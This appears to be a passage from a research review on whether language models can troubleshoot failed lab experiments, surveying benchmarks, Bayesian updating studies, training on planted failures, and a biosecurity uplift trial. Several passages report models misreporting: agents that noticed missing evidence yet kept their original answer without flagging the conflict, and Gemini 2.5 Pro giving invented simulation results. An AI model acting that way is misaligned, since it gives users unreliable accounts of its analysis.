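The larger model did better in every pair. But Duan and colleagues sorted the models by price, not parameter count, and the two Claude models also come from different generations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than GPT-4.1, so a cheap model from one family can beat an expensive one from another. All six models are now old, and none was tuned for the task.

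The larger models had serious weaknesses too. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the error rose from about 0.1 to 0.55 as the number of reactions grew from two to ten. All the models were especially bad at finding substances that speed up or slow down a reaction without being consumed. Watching which substances appear and disappear won't reveal these, so the agent has to suspect a particular substance, change its amount and see whether the reaction's speed changes. A contaminant that blocks a PCR is a similar case.

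All six models did better with experiments than without, so they made some use of the results. However, the measurements had no noise. In a real laboratory, a model would also have to decide whether a surprising result was just a bad measurement.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Newer agents often notice the clue but fail to follow it through. Li and Ho (2026) tested this in *GeneBench* with 103 simulated problems in genetics and related fields. The agent receives messy data files and has to estimate one or more quantities. Each problem has 3 to 13 decision points where a plausible mistake would make the final answer wrong. The agent can't order new experiments, but it has to keep revising its analysis as it finds faults in the data.

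In one problem, the recorded effect of a genetic variant has the wrong sign. GPT-5.4 detected the inconsistency and corrected the sign for an intermediate calculation, but then reported the original, wrong direction in its answer. GPT-5.5 made the same correction and kept it. After reading the models' accounts of their reasoning, Li and Ho concluded that most failures were like GPT-5.4's. The stronger model's main advantage was in acting on clues rather than noticing them.

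GPT-5.5 passed 25.0% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and pass rates fell as the number of decision points rose. A model that made each decision correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 26% of problems with six decisions and 5% of those with 13. Troubleshooting over several days also involves a series of decisions, although a researcher can often recognize a wrong one from the next result.

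On a harder set of 129 problems, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) reports the same gap between noticing and acting. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems, GPT-5.6 Terra 23.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna 16.5%, compared with 12.0% for GPT-5.5. A weaker model from a newer generation can therefore outperform the previous generation's best at this kind of work, although OpenAI made both the models and the test.

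Knowing the usual answer can also stop a model from revising. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Zhang and Li tested agents on 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made altered copies of the data. One copy lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and another reversed the evidence so that it supported a different answer. In a third, they changed only irrelevant details, such as the order of the cells, which affected the answers no more than rerunning the agent did.

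One question was which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported this in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer.

In the table, an answer counts as grounded in the evidence only if it was correct on the original data, the agent changed or qualified it when the evidence was removed, and the agent switched answers when the evidence was reversed.

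| Model | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Followed reversed evidence (%) | Grounded in the evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

Haiku, from Anthropic's cheapest line of models, was the least accurate but followed the evidence most. This is only mildly encouraging for small models, because the difference in ranking is not statistically significant with so few agents, and part of Haiku's lead comes from answers that it changed without any mention that evidence was missing.

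Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. A good scientist also doubts some results, but she would say that something was odd. If a PCR tube with no template produced a bright band, for example, she would point out the unexpected band and suspect contamination before concluding that DNA had been copied without a template.

To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so they had evidently been able to analyse the data even with the real gene names.

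Wide knowledge helps a model think of causes, but it can also make the model slow to drop one. A laboratory could try labelling its tubes A, B and C when it asks a model to interpret a result, and reveal their contents afterwards. It should also offer the model "the data are insufficient" as an answer. In Zhang and Li's tests, that option more than halved the credit Claude agents earned for answers the data no longer supported, without lowering their accuracy on intact data.

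### Small models can do the arithmetic

Small models can revise probabilities by Bayes' rule if they reason before answering and are given the numbers they need. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented sets of eight protein classes and six experiments that could distinguish them. They gave each model the starting probabilities and the probability of every experimental result for each class. After each experiment, the model had to state new probabilities, which the researchers compared with the exact ones.

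When the five models answered without reasoning, they all ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an exact program that chose its own experiments. Three of them (with 26, 31 and 35 billion parameters) could also reason before answering, and when they did, their probabilities came close to the exact values. One of these, Gemma-4-31B, matched the exact program throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

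In a harder version, no formula gives the exact answer, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response correctly called for a simulation but, with no way to run one, gave invented results. Once it could run Python, it matched the reference program. This supports the middle view, in which a small model uses a tool for such calculations, although Filbry and colleagues did not give the tool to a small model.

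Size seems to matter for models that aren't trained to reason before answering. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) covers five families of models trained only to predict text. The larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem.

These results are much better than those of the agents that neglected their evidence, probably because the model here receives a complete list of hypotheses and has to state its probabilities after every result. The PCR table is the same kind of problem, and a small reasoning model could probably fill it in. But it would still have to think of the primers as a possible cause and estimate for itself how often a sound control fails.

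### Training a model to revise

Small models can also learn to revise from examples, and the best examples are not always the correct answers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a game in which the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer, who then reveals which one she prefers. Over five rounds, the model should work out how much she cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

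The team fine-tuned three small models in two ways. Some copies learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the customer wanted. Others learned from a program that applied Bayes' rule to the customer's earlier choices and was often wrong in the first rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. Random choice would score 33%, and the Bayesian program scored 81%.

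| Model | Untuned | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The best untuned model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scored 58%. Training on the program's guesses raised the scores of much smaller models well above that.

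This is probably because the correct answer in the early rounds depends on facts the model can't yet know. Training on that answer rewards a lucky guess, whereas the program's choice reflects what the evidence supports so far. The same applies to records of failed experiments. After the size ladder shows up on the gel, for example, a missing reagent is the best guess, even if the cause later turns out to be the temperature. A laboratory that wants to teach a model to revise its diagnosis should therefore record what its experts thought likely after each check, as well as the cause they eventually found.

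Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over to recommending hotels and shopping for real products. This is more hopeful than Li and colleagues' result, in which a tuned question-chooser failed on unfamiliar puzzles. But the original task and these two all involve inferring a person's tastes from their choices, so they are more alike than troubleshooting a failed PCR and troubleshooting a failed cell culture.

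In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later examined whether the tuned Gemma model had learned to revise or only to imitate the program's choices. They could read estimates of the customer's preferences from the model's middle layers. Altering those estimates shifted the recommendations to some extent, so the model was at least partly using them. The tuned model agreed with the ideal choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct answers. When it was wrong, it usually leaned towards the second-best flight rather than the worst.

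More surprisingly, the copy trained on correct answers made recommendations that used only part of the information about the customer in its internal estimates. This resembles, on a much smaller scale, the gap in *GeneBench* between what models notice and what they act on. If both gaps have the same cause, it may partly be training that rewards only the final answer.

Models also need practice choosing which checks to run, and few laboratories could run thousands of real experiments to provide it. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) describes a solution from medicine. A language model simulates the clinic by generating a plausible result for any examination. A second model, DiagAgent, learns by reinforcement learning which examinations to request and when to stop and give a diagnosis. The same approach could work for failed experiments if the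 simulated results were realistic enough.

### Keeping track over many attempts

Revising a diagnosis also depends on remembering what has already happened. A researcher rarely describes a failure completely in her first message. She might mention an empty lane, then a new batch of enzyme, then a control she ran last week. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) introduced a way to test models on this. It splits a problem that would normally fit in one message into pieces, starting with the general question and adding one fact or condition at a time. Models score lower when they get the problem in pieces. Because the problem is the same in both forms, the difference comes from the conversation and not from the problem's difficulty.

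Qiu and colleagues extended the flight game from five rounds to 30 and saw no meaningful improvement in the untuned models. Newer small models keep track of the evidence for longer when reasoning is switched on. In a game of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B's probabilities stayed mostly consistent with its own earlier judgements for up to ten questions. Ten questions would cover many troubleshooting sessions, but each answer in the game was just yes or no, which takes up far less of a model's context than a week of protocols and gel photographs.

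Starting a new conversation can also make a model's probabilities inconsistent. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers could all be true together. For example, a film can't be more likely to score above 95% than above 90%. When they asked each question in a new chat, the answers broke such rules in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked all the questions in a single chat, Gemma-4-31B broke them in only one of 30 cases. A researcher who opens a new chat every morning could get a different ranking of causes each day, even with no new results. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the current probabilities and carrying it from one conversation to the next. For the failed PCR, that record could be a short table of causes and results, which the researcher could also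 check.

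## Whether artificial failures prepare a model for real ones

Laboratories seldom publish tables of the causes a researcher suspected and the results that ruled them out, though these would be good training material for a model. Papers report what worked, and records of failed runs stay in notebooks. Developers who need thousands of failures therefore usually create them by putting an error into a working protocol, machine or simulation. They then know the correct diagnosis, but a model trained on these failures may learn to find planted errors without learning to find those that arise on their own.

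### What papers leave out

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientific publishing filters out two kinds of knowledge. One is tacit knowledge, such as which reagents vary between suppliers and which protocols need unwritten adjustments. The other is knowledge of failure. For example, several groups working on battery materials may test and abandon the same family of compounds without any paper mentioning it. A search tool can't find either kind of knowledge because neither was published.

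*Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences* (2021) points out that an algorithm trained without failed reactions will tend to predict that any mixture of chemicals reacts. Bisht and colleagues summarise experiments by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) in which the correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49 when the training data had the same mix of outcomes as the published literature, which favours successes. For each of four reaction types, 37,000 to 190,000 published examples were not enough to train a useful model. A few thousand more varied examples improved predictions substantially.

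That is encouraging for a laboratory with few records, since variety seems to matter more than quantity. But these models predicted how well a reaction would work, which is a different task from explaining why one failed.

### How planted failures differ from real ones

A planted failure usually has one cause, as in TeleLogs, while real faults can develop together. Engineers test fault detectors on vibration recordings from ball bearings published by Paderborn University. According to *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), researchers damaged 12 of the bearings on purpose, on either the inner or the outer ring. Another 14 developed faults in accelerated wear tests, and three of those had damage to both rings.

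Two faults together can also produce a symptom that neither produces alone. Suppose a healthy PCR makes 100 nanograms of DNA and a band is visible on the gel from 10 nanograms upwards. An old template cuts the yield to a fifth, and so does a weak enzyme. (These figures are made up.)

| What is wrong | DNA made (nanograms) | Gel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | Bright band |
| Old template | 20 | Faint band |
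| Weak enzyme | 20 | Faint band |
| Forgotten reagent | 0 | Empty lane |
| Old template and weak enzyme | 4 | Empty lane |

A model trained on the first four rows learns that an empty lane means a forgotten reagent. If the template and the enzyme are both bad, the model will suggest repeating the PCR with every reagent included, and the lane will be empty again. Replacing only the template or only the enzyme then gives a faint band. In the single-fault cases, a faint band after a replacement meant the researcher had replaced the wrong thing, so the model would reject both true causes.

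Suppose this model correctly diagnoses 95% of single-fault cases. If 30 of a laboratory's next 100 failures combine an old template with a weak enzyme, the model will misdiagnose all 30 and get about 67 of the 100 right. It would still score 95% on a test made only of single planted errors. Covering combinations takes many more examples, because ten possible faults form 45 pairs.

The correct diagnosis is also less certain in real records. Someone who plants an error knows what it was, but a researcher with a deadline may replace the template and the reagents at the same time. If a band then appears, she will not know which of them caused the failure, so her notebook will record a fix but no diagnosis.

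Symptoms are usually cleaner in a simulation, too. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning in molecular biology, checks models' plans with a simulator. The paper acknowledges that no simulator can capture every variation in reagents, handling and growth. Its simulator also reports only the first error that blocks a plan, so it can't show whether the later steps would have worked.

A planted error normally causes the same failure every time, but a heating block with a loose connection may run cold only on some days. If a PCR fails on that block and then works on the second attempt, a model trained on repeatable failures might attribute the success to whatever the researcher changed in between.

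Finally, developers choose how often each planted error occurs. LabCompiler's developers, for example, planted four types of error in equal numbers. Equal numbers make a fair test, but a model trained on them can't learn which causes are common in a real laboratory. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models were already weak at judging which explanation was most likely.

### Does training on planted faults carry over?

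The bearings provide a direct test, although with small neural networks rather than language models. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* reports that detectors trained on deliberate damage generalise poorly to natural damage, so its experiments leave out the deliberately damaged bearings. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023) describes three networks trained on deliberate damage and tested on real faults. All three did worse when the bearings turned at a speed absent from training. Two still raised few false alarms but missed some faults, and the third had almost no ability to detect them.

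These bearings and their damage were physical, so a crude simulation can't explain the poor transfer. Deliberate damage evidently produces different vibrations from wear. Similarly, a PCR that fails because a reagent was left out may not look like one that fails because its enzyme has slowly lost activity.

The results from software are more hopeful. A planted bug really does make the program fail, and *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that expert judges could reliably distinguish its planted bugs from natural ones.

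Even so, the way developers create bugs affects how much a model learns from them. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing programs and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. These resembled human mistakes more closely than deliberate bugs did. Fine-tuning on 1,200 of them gave results 2% better than fine-tuning on 3,000 bugs from other collections. *RXSynth* (2026) cites similar findings by Alrashedy and colleagues, in which training on artificial bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones could work better than training on a larger, unfiltered set. In one case, training on the full artificial set made the model worse.

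Small models can also learn to handle several faults at once. *BuggyMLE* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on machine-learning programs with planted bugs, some with as many as five. In one five-bug task, the untuned model kept training extra models and never edited two of the faulty parts of the code. After reinforcement learning, the model fixed four bugs together, then traced the fifth from a test score no better than chance. Using a poor result to find a remaining cause resembles adaptive troubleshooting.

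The training carried over to real problems in other software, but only when it included tasks of every difficulty. Models trained on only the easy tasks or only the hard ones solved fewer of those problems than the untuned model. Training a laboratory model only on single, obvious errors might similarly make it worse at real failures.

Realistic errors are not always enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested whether planting errors in a model's worked calculations would teach it to correct its own. Training included about 100,000 wrong steps, which covered nearly all the mistakes the model naturally made in multiplication, but the method still failed. A training set for a troubleshooting model could therefore include every common fault and still not teach the model to notice that its own diagnosis is wrong.

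In laboratory work, what LabCompiler learned from planted errors did help with students' real ones. But each student protocol had a single clear mistake of a familiar type, so most of the usual differences between planted and real failures were absent.

### What records of real failures can teach

The best evidence that laboratories' own failures are useful comes from chemistry. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model on one laboratory's archive of attempts to make crystals, including unpublished failures. *Scaling Science* (2026) reports that the model's recommended conditions succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by human experts. The model chose conditions for new experiments instead of diagnosing old ones, and it was not a language model. Still, the archive evidently contained information that helped it beat the experts.

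Larger collections exist. *Judging Chemical Reaction Practicality From Positive Sample only Learning* (2019) used 12,225 failed reactions from the experiment records of partner laboratories, or 8,797 after removing duplicates and standardising the rest. In another set from the same source, a failure is a reaction with a yield of 0%. A model can learn from such a label which reactions are likely to fail, but not whether a reaction failed because the chemistry was impossible or because someone used a spoiled reagent. To learn diagnosis, it would also need records of the checks that followed and the cause they revealed.

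Artificial failures can partly make up for a shortage of real records. Bisht and colleagues describe an experiment by Toniato and colleagues (2025) on a model that predicts the products of chemical reactions. The model was trained on 396,145 patented reactions and correctly predicted 52.9% of the products in one family of reactions. Reinforcement learning with 22 successful reactions and 748 artificial failures raised this to 58.6%, while fine-tuning on the 22 successes alone raised it to only 54.9%. With 220 successes, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. The two approaches differ in training method as well as data, so the failures may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that artificial failures help most when successful examples are scarce.

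Real records can also serve as a test. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, presents 20 tasks built from the archives of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agent gets the records that existed when a laboratory had to decide what to do next, but not the laboratory's conclusions or choice. It must then commit to a next step, which Reilly and colleagues grade against 20 to 22 criteria based on the real decision.

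GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so they apparently failed to see when it applied. However, the laboratory's choice may not have been the only sensible one, each agent attempted each task only once, and the test didn't include a small model.

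### Whether good advice leads to working experiments

A correct diagnosis helps only if someone can act on it. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised biosecurity trial of whether AI helps inexperienced people carry out laboratory work that could be misused.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks, from accurate pipetting to much longer procedures. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

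The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is compatible with AI changing the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it or to more than two and a half times that rate. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

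Experts and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger benefit, predicting that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. The trial did show some signs of a smaller benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

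The trial also shows how hard it can be to get help from a model when work goes wrong. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, and a model can't detect that cells look unhealthy without one. However, people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements that text describes poorly.

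The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the other group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors adds that such trials measure the users' skill together with the model's. They may therefore underestimate what the model could do for someone who uses it well.

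Wrong advice was also a large part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The original analysis had made poor practical skills look like the main obstacle, because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials and only 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials.

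The success rate for the practical work could therefore be as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%). Those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, so their failures may have had two causes. The notebooks showed at least one of these causes, which the request forms did not show.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and think that future trials could find a larger benefit. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes made a standard molecular biology protocol 79 times more efficient. That study was not a randomised trial, and improving a protocol that already works is different from finding out why one has failed.

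The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test small models, so it can't show how useful one would be. It does show that a high score on written troubleshooting questions is weak evidence of practical help, because o3, one of the models available to participants, had already beaten most virologists on them. A trained researcher would probably get more from the same advice than a novice, since she could photograph the right part of the gel and question an implausible answer. Being able to catch mistakes would matter even more with a small model that makes more of them.
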